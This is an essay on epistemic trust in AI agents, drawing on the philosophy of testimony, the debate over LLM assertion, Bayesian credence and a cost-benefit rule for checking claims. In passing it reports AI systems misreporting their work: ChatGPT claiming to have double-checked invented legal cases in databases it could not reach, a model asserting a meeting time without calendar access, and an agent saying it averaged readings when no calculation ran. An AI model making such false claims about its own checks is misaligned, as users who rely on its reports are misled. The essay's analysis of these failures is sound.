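# Epistemic trust in artificial agents: checking their assertions and handling unconfirmed hypotheses

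## What it means to take an agent's word

Epistemic trust means relying on what a source says to be true. People extend it to doctors, newspapers and strangers, and now to AI systems that answer questions in ordinary language. Philosophers study the human case as testimony, asking how one person's statement can give another person a reason to believe it. Most of what anyone knows about history, medicine or distant countries comes from testimony. David Hume, quoted in *Testimony* (Gelfert, 2018), thought there was "no species of reasoning more common, more useful". A newer question is how much of this applies when the source is an artificial agent, meaning an AI system that can search, run programs and carry out multi-step tasks as well as write text.

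Suppose a woman in a farming district asks such an agent whether her river is getting dirtier, and it answers in three sentences. The first states that the World Health Organization's guideline value for nitrate in drinking water is 50 milligrams per litre, and links to a WHO document. The second states that the agent averaged the readings in the spreadsheet she uploaded, and that they rose by 12 percent between 2015 and 2024. The third states that the new dairy farms upstream are the cause.

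The agent makes all three claims in the same tone, but she needs different grounds for believing each. She can check the guideline by opening the link, so she relies mostly on the WHO rather than on the agent. No public page will confirm the 12 percent, so to believe that figure she needs some reason to think that the agent opened her file, ran the calculation and copied the result correctly. The remark about the dairy farms is a conjecture that nothing else in the answer supports, though it might justify a look at the farms. She also cannot rely on the phrasing to tell these cases apart, because current models frequently mix up established fact, inference, opinion and speculation, as Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google.

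### Assertion, testimony and trust

An assertion is a statement put forward as true, as opposed to a guess, a question or a supposition. Testimony is assertion considered as a source of belief for those who hear or read it. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) starts from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's definition, under which a speaker testifies to something by an act of communication if the speaker reasonably intends to convey it, or if the audience reasonably takes the act as conveying it. Sylvia Plath's diaries count, although she did not write them for readers. Lackey excludes AI answers because she holds that testimony comes only from persons, even though these answers seem to meet the audience condition.

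Many philosophers similarly restrict what counts as trust. Annette Baier argued that trust, unlike reliance, can be betrayed and not just disappointed. When a bridge collapses, its builders may have betrayed the people on it, but the bridge itself cannot have. In Baier's sense, it may be a mistake to speak of trusting a chatbot. Epistemic trust, as defined above, requires only reliance on the source for truth.

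*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) uses a distinction, going back to work by Edward Craig, between a mere source of information and an informant. People check only whether a thermometer reads correctly, but they also care whether an informant is honest. The two standard requirements for a trustworthy speaker are competence, which means tending to be right about the kind of question at hand, and sincerity, which means saying what one takes to be true. A speaker may meet only one of these requirements, as an honest fool or a lying expert does.

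It is hard to say whether a machine is sincere, because it is unclear whether an AI system takes anything to be true. Marchal and colleagues judge behaviour instead. An agent meets their standard if it reliably does what an honest speaker does, which includes admitting where its knowledge stops. They also ask that it lay out its evidence so that others can prove it wrong. In the river case, an agent that averaged the wrong column has failed in competence, while one that reports an average when no calculation took place has failed in honesty, regardless of what went on inside it.

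### Trust by default, or only on grounds

Philosophers disagree about how much reason a hearer needs to believe a speaker. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Social Epistemology* credits the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid with the principle of credulity, a right to trust the word of others. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) describes Tyler Burge's modern version, the Acceptance Principle, under which a person may accept what someone presents as true if it is intelligible, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Burge insists that this entitlement does not rest on experience, so a hearer need not have noticed that speakers are usually right.

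The rival position goes back to Hume. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, formulates it as three conditions. The hearer must have positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, those reasons must not rest on more testimony, and there must be no outstanding evidence against it. Elizabeth Fricker (1994), the position's best-known recent defender, found that the case for default trust depends on the claim that hearers cannot, in general, independently confirm that a given speaker is trustworthy. If so, anything people learn from testimony must be learned without such confirmation. Fricker rejected this argument because she denied that such confirmation is generally impossible.

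Each side can point to cases that the other has trouble explaining. A traveller in an unfamiliar city asks a passer-by for directions to the hotel and believes the answer, which seems reasonable even though the traveller knows nothing about the passer-by. Three-year-olds learn from their parents without having checked the parents' record. (Goldman suggests that even small children may have evidence, since they can see that adults who talk about a cat are looking at one.) Lackey gives a case for the other side, in which aliens drop a notebook on the road. It seems to be written in English and to report that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report but would still be silly to believe it.

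Fricker's view also faces an empirical objection. She wants hearers to monitor speakers for signs of untrustworthiness, but *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian, 2010) concludes from the psychology of lie detection that monitoring does about as well as blind trust, because people are poor at spotting lies.

For AI, Fricker's view seems stronger than Reid's, whatever the truth about people. Reid based his defence of credulity on human nature: people are disposed to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, and they have some sense of when to withhold belief. Nobody has shown that language models are disposed to tell the truth, and a person meeting one for the first time is in some ways closer to the finder of the notebook than to the lost traveller. Confirming what an AI system says is also unusually easy, though confirmation was supposed to be unavailable. Anyone can ask a system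 the same question many times with small changes, and millions of users can compare its answers. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, points out that questioning a human being this way would be rude and, at that scale, impossible.

Goldman declined to settle the general dispute and used an example to show why it can wait. A driver sits in a parked car with closed eyes and hears someone nearby describing the make and colour of each passing car. On either theory, the driver has some reason to believe the descriptions. Then the driver looks and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold and not facing the road. On either theory, the driver no longer has that reason. Evidence about the speaker's position can support or defeat a belief that began as default trust.

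*The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a model that states that a meeting is at 3 PM although it has no access to the calendar. The meeting may well be at three, but once the user learns that the model couldn't check, its statement is no longer a reason to turn up then.

### How a language model comes to produce a claim

To judge whether an agent was in a position to know what it asserts, we need to know roughly where its sentences come from. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues describe the basic training in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*. The algorithm receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word, or piece of a word. It compares the prediction with what came next, adjusts its internal weights to reduce the difference, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers then train the model further on example dialogues and on ratings of its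 answers. When a user types a question, the model produces a likely continuation, piece by piece.

When a model makes a claim from its training alone, it has no document to consult and reconstructs the claim from patterns in everything it has processed. Even if the claim is correct, it may have no single source that anyone could name. This weakness was easy to see in early systems. In March 2023, Heersmink or a co-author asked ChatGPT for the date of the Mona Lisa, and it gave 1802, while Google's search engine gave 1503.

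The agent may instead search for information. It adds the text of the pages it finds to the user's question, and the model writes its answer as a continuation of the combined text. The pages influence the answer but don't fully determine it, so a reader has to consider both whether the page is right and whether the agent has reported it faithfully.

When a model uses a tool, it writes a command or code, an ordinary program runs it, and the model receives the result as text. The arithmetic is then as reliable as the program, but the model can still choose the wrong calculation or misreport the result.

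The write-up is the problem, because the same process of prediction produces its wording whichever route the agent took. The words "I averaged the readings" can appear even if nothing computed an average. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) studied a related case, the statements chatbots make about their own minds. The stock denial of consciousness was almost absent from the mass of text on which models first train, but common in the small, selected set of example dialogues used later. Šekrst proposes reference and causation as conditions for using a machine's self-report as evidence. In the river example, "12 percent" would have to refer to a particular run of the calculation, and that run would have to be the cause of the figure's appearing in the answer. The user is better off than someone asking about machine consciousness, because a calculation leaves a log that she can ask to see,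 and she can also repeat the calculation herself.

### Is it assertion at all?

Many philosophers would object to calling the agent's sentences assertions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) take the most extreme position. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that a language model cannot plausibly have those intentions.

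Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and must be open to sanction by those it deals with. On their account, a model trained only to predict text does not meet the first condition. A model that developers have tuned for correctness may meet it, but still cannot be sanctioned. Users do mark down an unreliable chatbot, and training on human ratings makes models sensitive to those judgments, but Butlin and Viebahn think sanction also requires that losing credibility be bad for the chatbot. They imagine a thermometer that cleans and resets itself after enough people press its complaints button. It responds to criticism, but nobody would say it had a reputation to lose.

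The case that chatbots make assertions is stronger than these arguments may suggest. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, point out that being informative is arguably what chatbots are for, and part of why they stay in use. People don't complain about false statements in a short story they asked a chatbot to write, but they do complain about fabrication, where a model presents false content as fact. That complaint makes sense only if some outputs do present things as fact. Chatbots also behave much as asserters should, giving reasons when challenged and often retracting claims shown to be wrong. Williams and Bayne also cite Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns of internal activity in two LLaMA-family models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting those patterns could make the models treat false statements as true, so the models have at least something like beliefs.

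Williams and Bayne place chatbots between making noise and asserting something. They compare them to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks about the day. They call this proto-assertion, though chatbots have a different mix of strengths from toddlers. One could argue that chatbots fully assert things by following Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who suspect that existing theories of assertion fit human beings too closely and expect a more abstract theory to include machines. Williams and Bayne doubt it, partly because Cappelen and Dever have not supplied that theory.

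Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, tries to keep the strict theories of meaning without concluding that every user is deluded. On this view, talking to a chatbot is a game of make-believe in which its text is a prop, as a doll is a prop for a baby. The game can have a serious purpose. People treat a pocket calculator as if it answered questions, though it understands no numerals, and they learn sums from it because its outputs match the mathematics. Williams and Bayne reply that this underrates modern chatbots by putting them on the same level as calculators. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) reports that Ruyant's 2026 revival of the fiction view has a built-in limit, since it holds only to the extent that direct input from the world plays no part in training. The paper itself argues that a text-trained model inherits traces of human testimony without the standing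 of a testifier, and that these traces support belief only where the corrections people made to the record have survived training.

Freiman's proposal starts from the user. Freiman coins the term AI-testimony for output that expresses a proposition, that an AI generated and delivered with no other human directly involved, and that strikes the hearer much as human testimony would. The definition covers a chatbot's answer, but not a recorded station announcement or a friend's text message read aloud by a phone. The proposal is weak as an account of knowledge, because the only condition Freiman adds is that the proposition must be true. Under the proposal as written, a lucky guess would count as knowledge.

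Iizuka sorts beliefs by how the recipient uses the AI's output. A recipient who takes it at face value treats the AI as a testifier, while one who corrects for its known quirks treats it as an instrument, much as the owner of a clock set ten minutes fast reads 1:55 and concludes that it is 1:45. Iizuka's own case is a chatbot that kept mistranslating technical philosophical terms into Japanese. Its translations became usable once the pattern of errors was familiar. An instrument must be stable, but it can be useful even when much of its output is wrong.

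For the woman with the river, the dispute matters mainly when something goes wrong. If the agent asserted the 12 percent, it may be responsible for the figure. If it did not, either the company behind it is responsible or nobody is. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (Löhr 2025) argues that treating chatbots as proxies for people does not close this gap, which leaves a choice between denying that chatbots speak and widening the notion of responsibility. The dispute also affects default trust, because Burge's principle covers what someone presents as true and may not apply to a sentence that nobody presented.

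The dispute over whether an artificial agent's outputs have meaning or count as testimony has little bearing on whether they can serve as evidence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from outputs they consider meaningless. Mallory says explicitly that whether to trust a chatbot is a separate question from what its words mean. Elizabeth Fricker, who calls automated station announcements "fake testimony", agrees that a traveller who learns that they are automated still has her grounds for believing the train times (Freiman discusses the passage). One can therefore call the things an agent puts forward as true its assertions without taking a side in the dispute.

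### Degrees of belief

Belief need not be all or nothing. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. The prior is the credence a claim has before the new evidence counts. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem ties these together most simply in terms of odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

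odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Iizuka gives an example in which an AI's statements on some subject are true 60 percent of the time, and a reader judges both true and false statements correctly 90 percent of the time. The prior odds that a statement is true are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Suppose the reader judges a statement to be true. That judgement is 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as probable if the statement is true as if it is false, so the new odds are 1.5 × 9 = 13.5, which is a credence of 13.5/14.5, or about 0.93. Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 100 statements, the reader accepts 54 of the 60 true ones and 4 of the 40 false ones, so 54 of the 58 accepted statements, or 93 percent, are true.

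So a mediocre source can yield good beliefs if the reader is a good judge. This depends on the reader judging correctly 90 percent of the time, and Iizuka does not claim to know that readers are that accurate with AI, whose errors may not look like human errors. A reader who judges correctly 60 percent of the time has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 and reaches a credence of 0.69. At 50 percent the ratio is 1, and the credence stays at 0.6, the source's own reliability. If Michaelian is right about how little people gain by watching a speaker for signs of lying, readers who rely on demeanour alone will be correct only about 50 percent of the time.

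A reader who cannot judge the content of a claim needs other evidence. Goldman asked how a layperson could reasonably prefer one of two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's; agreement from other experts; appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts, including formal credentials; the experts' interests and biases; and their track records. All five have some counterpart for AI agents, but the arguments need particular care because language models write fluently whether or not they are right. Goldman accepted that an expert who keeps answering objections when the rival cannot probably knows more, but warned that quick and polished replies may only show skill in debate.

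## Deciding whether a claim needs checking

An agent can make claims much faster than anyone can check them, so its users have to accept some of them on trust. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard argues that nobody gains knowledge this way. Even if he is right, people often act sensibly on claims they don't know to be true, and whether a particular claim needs checking depends largely on how much harm a mistake would do.

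### Pritchard's safety argument

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, first sets aside the trust that people place in one another. An informant who deserves it must at least believe what they say. Lackey's example of a creationist schoolteacher, who teaches evolution well because her job requires it, fails this condition, and Pritchard thinks that pupils who found out would feel betrayed. He holds that generative AI has no beliefs at all, so this kind of trust does not apply to it. That leaves the trust people place in objects such as parachutes and cars, and his main argument runs as follows:

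1. Relying on something is appropriate only if the outcome is safe, meaning that it could not easily have gone wrong.
2. Knowledge also requires safety. A person knows something only if the belief, formed in that way, could not easily have been false.
3. Generative AI is reliable, in that its answers are very probably right, but they could easily have been wrong.
4. So a person whose only reason for believing something is that it came from an AI system does not know it, even if it is true.

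Pritchard explains safety with a thrill-seeker who hangs off the side of a penthouse. The thrill-seeker may survive the evening, as does someone watching television indoors, but could easily have fallen. Reliability, in his sense, depends only on probability. He imagines a parachute that opens 99 percent of the time but has a design flaw that brings it close to failing on every jump. He would not trust this parachute, although it is reliable. On his account, skydivers carry a reserve because two parachutes could not easily both fail on the same jump.

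The example of a lottery supports the premise about knowledge. Someone who concludes from the long odds alone that their ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but they don't know that it has lost, because it would have won if a few balls had fallen differently. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know, since newspapers take great care to print the right numbers.

Pritchard cites fabrication as evidence that AI is unsafe. Models invent facts and even sources, and usually withdraw them as soon as the user objects. He thinks an honestly mistaken speaker would not give in so readily and a liar would stick to the story, so he concludes that the model is indifferent to truth. He also mentions image systems that describe one picture correctly but fail on another that people can't distinguish from it.

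He argues against trusting AI without independent support, not against using it. A user who expects fabrications and checks for them can have a safe basis for belief, and so knowledge.

### Can a reliable source be unsafe?

Pritchard's parachute example supports the argument less than it seems to. A failure rate of one in a hundred is enough to explain why people would refuse to jump, without the concept of safety. The reserve also improves reliability. If each parachute opens 99 percent of the time and they fail independently, both fail only once in 10,000 jumps. An umbrella that opens 99 percent of the time is good enough, which suggests that the example depends largely on how bad a failure would be.

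Suppose that a lottery ticket wins once in ten million draws and that a newspaper misprints the winning numbers once in a million. Someone who reads the numbers in the newspaper is then ten times as likely to be wrong as a ticket holder who concludes from the odds alone that the ticket lost. Most people would still say that the reader knows the numbers and that the ticket holder doesn't know the ticket lost. So knowledge seems to require something besides a high probability of being right, and a source could be 99 percent reliable and lack it.

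It is less clear that this should affect what people do. Pritchard asks readers to imagine that an acquaintance tears up their lottery ticket because the odds of winning are so low. He thinks they would be appalled because the acquaintance did not know that the ticket had lost. But with a prize of $10 million, the ticket was worth a dollar on average, and looking up the result would have taken almost no effort. The check was therefore worth making whether or not the acquaintance knew that the ticket had lost.

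The claim that AI answers could easily have been wrong depends on how models behave, and some of Pritchard's evidence for it is weak. A model that retracts its answer whenever a user objects may do so because developers trained it on users' ratings, and it might retract a true claim just as quickly. Marks and Tegmark found internal patterns that track whether a statement is true, which also counts against models being completely indifferent to truth. Pritchard supports the point about images with a 2019 paper, which predates today's chatbots. Nikolaj Pedersen used similar evidence at UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026) to argue that many true beliefs based on AI fall short of knowledge, but the failures in this evidence come mostly from images that someone altered to fool the system.

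Stronger evidence comes from *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026), which lists unsupported claims and misattributed evidence among the failures that current systems still have. The paper stresses that a model may do impressively well at one task and fail at a neighbouring one, and that the user may not notice the change. A true answer is unsafe in Pritchard's sense if a slightly different question would have produced a false one.

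Pritchard treats generative AI as a single source, but how easily an agent could be wrong varies a great deal from one claim to another. An agent recalling a minor poet's birth date from training alone could easily get it wrong, whereas one copying the nitrate guideline from the World Health Organization's page could not. Pritchard suspects that agents inherit the faults of the generative models inside them, but he leaves the argument for another occasion.

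Reliabilists reply differently. They hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) applies this view to algorithms under the name computational reliabilism. On this account, nobody has to follow what happens inside an algorithm to be justified in relying on it. The justification comes from the algorithm's technical performance, the quality of the science that went into it, and scrutiny by its users.

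Durán answers an objection from Paul Humphreys that resembles Pritchard's. Humphreys held that one egregious error can be enough to stop considering an algorithm reliable, even if it hardly changes the success rate. His objection would apply to a face-recognition system with an excellent record that places an innocent person at the scene of a crime. Durán replies that it matters whether the error was random. If a second run under similar conditions produces the same error, the fault is probably systematic, and the earlier grounds for relying on the system were inadequate, incorrect or incomplete. If the error does not recur, it may have been bad luck, and the system can still be considered reliable.

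Some errors leave no chance to try again. The Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch because software reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked, could not store the new rocket's higher horizontal velocity. Durán says people had relied on the wrong evidence of reliability, which seems correct, but that diagnosis did not help anyone at the time of the launch. In his reply, he defends a general judgment about a system, but a user with a single answer needs to know whether to act on that answer.

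### Authority and style

People normally decide what to believe without investigating every claim. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, lists five methods they use to judge what they read online and argues that all five work badly with chatbots. They can consider the authority of the source, whether it writes like someone who knows the subject, and whether the content is plausible. They can also test the source on questions they can already answer, or compare several sources. Magnus thinks that judging plausibility can only rule claims out, that success on known questions is a poor guide to the next answer, and that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one. Authority and style deserve attention before any checking starts, because readers judge them at a glance.

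Magnus denies that a chatbot could be an authority. He argues that it models how people write but not the world they write about, so everything it produces is bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech without concern for whether it is true. He imagines a language model that has learned chess from transcripts of games mixed with commentary and gossip. It might play a decent game, but it would sometimes make an illegal move, or tell a story about Bobby Fischer instead of moving. Kenneth Li and colleagues found an internal representation of the board in a model trained only on Othello games. Magnus accepts this, but points out that a chatbot's training text also includes other material, such as discussions of Shakespeare's Othello.

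His real-life example is from 2023, when a judge fined two lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real. It replied that it had double-checked and found them in legal databases, which it had no way of consulting.

Magnus's examples come from the chatbots of that year, including ChatGPT 3.5, and this part of his argument is now dated. He says that finding citations is a job for ordinary database queries, but an agent can now run those queries, and it can pass a chess position to a chess program. The authority then belongs to the database or the program, and the user only has to ask whether the agent passed on the result correctly. Ted Mark, another speaker at the UC Irvine conference, treats a language model as a reporter of what some expert would say. He holds that a user is justified in believing a claim if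 a real authority asserts it, the model reliably reports that assertion, and the user has good reason to think so. The user can get that reason from a link or a log, but not from the agent's own statement that it has checked.

Philosophers still disagree about whether an AI system could be an authority in its own right. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that it could not, because nobody can hold it accountable. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, explains why accountability matters in research. Scientists accept instruments they don't understand as long as a trustworthy person does and takes responsibility for them, but many AI applications have no such person. Rico Hauswald, whose work Mizrahi was criticising, replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, asking in his title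 why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines".

Hauswald's question is a good one, because a thermometer has no concern for the truth either and is usually right. Frankfurt's label describes a speaker's attitude and doesn't measure how often the output is false. Accountability does make a practical difference. A doctor who may lose a licence has a reason to check before speaking, and a patient harmed by bad advice can sue, whereas a user who relies on an agent's false claim often bears the loss alone.

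Magnus's argument about style has held up better. Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, because people usually pick up the language of a field while learning its content. A language model learns the language whether or not it gets the content right. If its false answers read just as well as its true ones, good style has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the reader's credence. This remains a problem with better models, because their mistakes are as well written as the rest of their output.

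### When a check is worth its cost

A simple calculation can do what a glance at the source cannot. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would catch the error, *L* the loss from acting on a false claim, and *c* the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the user pays *c* and still suffers the loss whenever the claim is wrong and the check misses it, which comes to *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The check is worth making if

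*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent whether a new product needs a permit. The agent says no, and answers of this kind are wrong 5 percent of the time. A call to an adviser would cost $15 and catch 80 percent of errors. If the fine for selling without a permit is $2,000, the call saves 0.05 × 0.8 × $2,000 = $80 on average, so the shopkeeper should make it. If the fine is $100, the call saves only $4 on average and is not worth $15. The call breaks even at a fine of $375.

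The same calculation shows that knowing a source is "99 percent reliable" isn't enough to decide whether to check its claim. With *p* at 0.01, the check saves an average of $16 against the larger fine, which makes it barely worth making, but only 80 cents against the smaller one, which doesn't justify it. For a parachute, where *L* is a life, almost any inspection is worth doing.

The rule applies to each claim in an answer separately. The woman asking about her river can open the WHO link in a few seconds, so even a small risk justifies the click. Recalculating the 12 percent rise takes a few minutes, which is worth doing if she plans to complain to the council. The statement about the dairy farms is a conjecture, and a public accusation could do her serious harm. She should not repeat it without looking into it first.

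Catching an error may not save the whole loss. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker who catches an AI mistake has to redo the task. If a correction costs the shopkeeper $300, the saving falls from $80 to 0.05 × 0.8 × $1,700 = $68. More thorough checking can also cost more in the model, since obvious errors turn up early and the rest may take a recalculation or an expert. If another $60 would raise the chance of catching an error from 80 to 95 percent, it would save at most another 0.05 × 0.15 × $2,000 = $15, so the shopkeeper should stop after the first call.

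A check is also worthless if no possible result would change the decision. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave language models 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test a collaborator before relying on it. Skipping the test was the better choice in 32 of them. In one, a test cost 0.30 and lowered the expected loss by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models paid for it. Many of the tests had no expected value because they would have refined the model's opinion of the collaborator without changing what the model did next.

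### What the rule leaves out

The rule needs a value for *p*, and users seldom have a good one, but a rough estimate is often enough. With a $2,000 fine at stake, the call is worth making at any error rate above about 0.9 percent, so the shopkeeper does not need to know whether the true rate is 3 or 8 percent. Users need a better estimate when the error rate is near the threshold.

The rule also assumes that the person who checks a claim bears the loss if it is wrong. An employee who reviews an agent's work may spend time and effort on a check that mostly benefits the employer or a customer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that skimming becomes the rational choice when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for a reviewer who means to be careful. It also reports experiments in which people engaged more with an AI's output when checking took less effort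 or when the consequences of an error were more salient.

Some losses are hard to put in dollars. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often a person should confirm the steps of a multi-step task, and the only loss it counts is time. It acknowledges that an agent may also email the wrong person or permanently delete a file, and suggests studying compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the system seems. Such checkpoints are sensible where one mistake could be ruinous, because good results on average don't help someone who can't recover from a single failure.

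Users' attention is also limited. Even if each check is worthwhile on its own, there may be too many to carry out in a day. *Alignment Debt* (2025) says researchers have studied this cumulative burden less than checking in medicine or law. *PA-User* (2026) accounts for limited attention by giving its simulated user a limited amount of effort and the option to discard an item instead of accepting or checking it. Discarding is often the best response to a doubtful claim that the user can do without.

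Checking a claim also gives the user evidence about how far to rely on the agent next time, and it keeps the user in practice. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) cites a randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics. On an exam taken without chatbots, students who had practised with an unrestricted chatbot scored lower than those who had practised without one. Trattner's own theory, which he has tested only in simulations, is that people learn to judge claims mainly through the checks they make themselves, so they may learn less from an assistant that seems infallible than from one they know to be fallible.

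### How often people check, and what influences them

In experiments, people check AI answers less than they should and accept many wrong ones. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments in which 1,372 participants solved puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer and could consult an AI that was sometimes wrong. They accepted its correct answers 93 percent of the time and its wrong answers 80 percent of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking* (Orland, 2026) gives a somewhat lower figure across all trials, with people accepting faulty reasoning 73.2 percent of the time and overruling it 19.7 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave found this uncritical acceptance more common among people who trusted AI more, took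 less pleasure in thinking hard, or scored lower on fluid intelligence.

These people were not necessarily worse off for using the AI. Trattner reports that in the first experiment, the AI's correct advice raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points, while its wrong advice lowered it by about 15. If those effects held steady, the advice would help on average as long as it was right more than 37.5 percent of the time. People can rely on the AI too much and still benefit overall, which is part of what makes the habit hard to break. The stakes were much lower than in medicine or law, so we can't tell from these results how people behave when an error would ruin them.

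*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether explanations and source links help. In a preregistered experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with the help of a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but participants weren't told this. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The table gives the share of participants whose final answer agreed with Theta's.

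| What Theta provided | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(The questions were hard ones that most people get wrong unaided, which is probably why the bare wrong answers were more convincing than the bare right ones.)

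Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. This fits Magnus's point about style, since a model can write a fluent explanation for either answer. Sources raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. When an explanation came with the sources, most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers disappeared.

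Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, and participants clicked in only 26 percent of the cases where they could have. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked got the right answer 37.0 percent of the time, against 24.2 percent for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference may be because more careful people clicked. Most who clicked when Theta was wrong still gave the wrong answer, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. A link is useful only if the reader can find the passage that bears on the claim, so Karnatak and colleagues argue that citations alone do not give users the means to check.

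These figures suggest that a glance at a source catches far fewer errors than the 80 percent in the shopkeeper's example, but it is much cheaper. Participants who clicked spent about a minute longer on the question, which is worth 50 cents to someone who values an hour at $30. If clicking caused the whole 12.8-point improvement, it saves an average of 64 cents on a claim with a 5 percent chance of being wrong and a $100 loss (0.05 × 0.128 × $100). The glance is then just worth making in a case where the $15 call was not.

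People also missed errors that were visible in the answer itself. One of Theta's explanations stated that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave the two populations as 430 million and 213 million, which is about half. When an explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, 69.7 percent of participants still agreed with it, compared with 83.3 percent when the explanation was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, so the comparison is rough.

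People also under-rely on AI. About a third of participants rejected Theta's correct answers when they came with no explanation or sources, and some wrote that they took the missing links as a warning sign. Karnatak and colleagues cite older work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people abandoned automated advice after seeing minor errors in it, even though it was better than the alternative. But seeing failures can also make people more careful. In research Trattner reviews, people who had seen an automated aid fail checked its advice more than people who had only heard that it could. One remedy he covers is requiring users to give their own answer before they see the AI's, which reduces over-reliance and takes little effort.

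## Checking a claim against sources and observations

Opening the right page is only part of checking a claim, as the experiment with Theta showed. The reader also needs to know which statement the page should confirm and what would count against that statement.

### Splitting an answer into claims

An agent's answer usually combines several claims. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a program that splits medical answers into single facts and checks each one against sources. A person can do the same by hand. The three sentences about the river contain at least four claims, and the woman's question adds another.

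| Claim | What would show it false |
|---|---|
| The WHO guideline value for nitrate is 50 milligrams per litre | The WHO document gives another figure |
| The agent averaged the readings in her file | The log shows no calculation, or one that left out some rows |
| The average rose by 12 percent between 2015 and 2024 | Her own calculation gives a different result |
| The river is getting dirtier | The samples came from different places or seasons in the two years |
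| The new dairy farms are the cause | Nitrate rose just as much upstream of the farms, or before they opened |

She asked whether the river is getting dirtier, but the agent never stated that it is. Even a correct average could mislead her if most of the 2024 samples came from the months when nitrate is highest. It helps to fill in the right-hand column before opening any sources, because almost anything written about the same subject can seem to support the claim.

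She only has to check the claims on which her conclusion depends. To find them, she can suppose that each claim is false and see whether the conclusion still holds. A request that the council test the water depends on the rise being real but not on the farms being responsible, whereas a letter accusing the farmers depends on both.

Then she checks the evidence and writes down what she finds, with the date and the exact passage or figure. Her notes should distinguish evidence that contradicts a claim from a search that found nothing. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, includes an example of mistaking the second for the first. Perplexity, an AI search service, found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute, and answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made one.

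### Four questions about a citation

When an agent cites a source for a claim, the reader can ask whether the source exists, contains the claim, is the original source, and is right. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, observes that an ordinary list of citations often shows only that the sources exist, and sometimes not even that.

Searching for a cited paper's exact title is a quick way to check that it exists, and is more reliable than glancing at the reference. A model may invent a paper outright or attach the wrong authors, year or journal to a real one. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 100 hallucinated citations in papers from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Two thirds were completely invented, and all 100 had several details wrong. Invented references often carry the names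 of real and prominent researchers, so a familiar name is weak evidence that a paper exists.

A real source may not contain the claim it is cited for. In January 2026, the plaintiffs in a Delaware dispute over legal fees filed a brief that cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* They cited it for the principle that fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to act in someone else's interest, almost always have financial interests aligned with those of the organisations they serve. The case is a real 2002 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, but it concerns the use of company funds for personal benefit. The principle does not appear in it, as Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) pointed out in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*.

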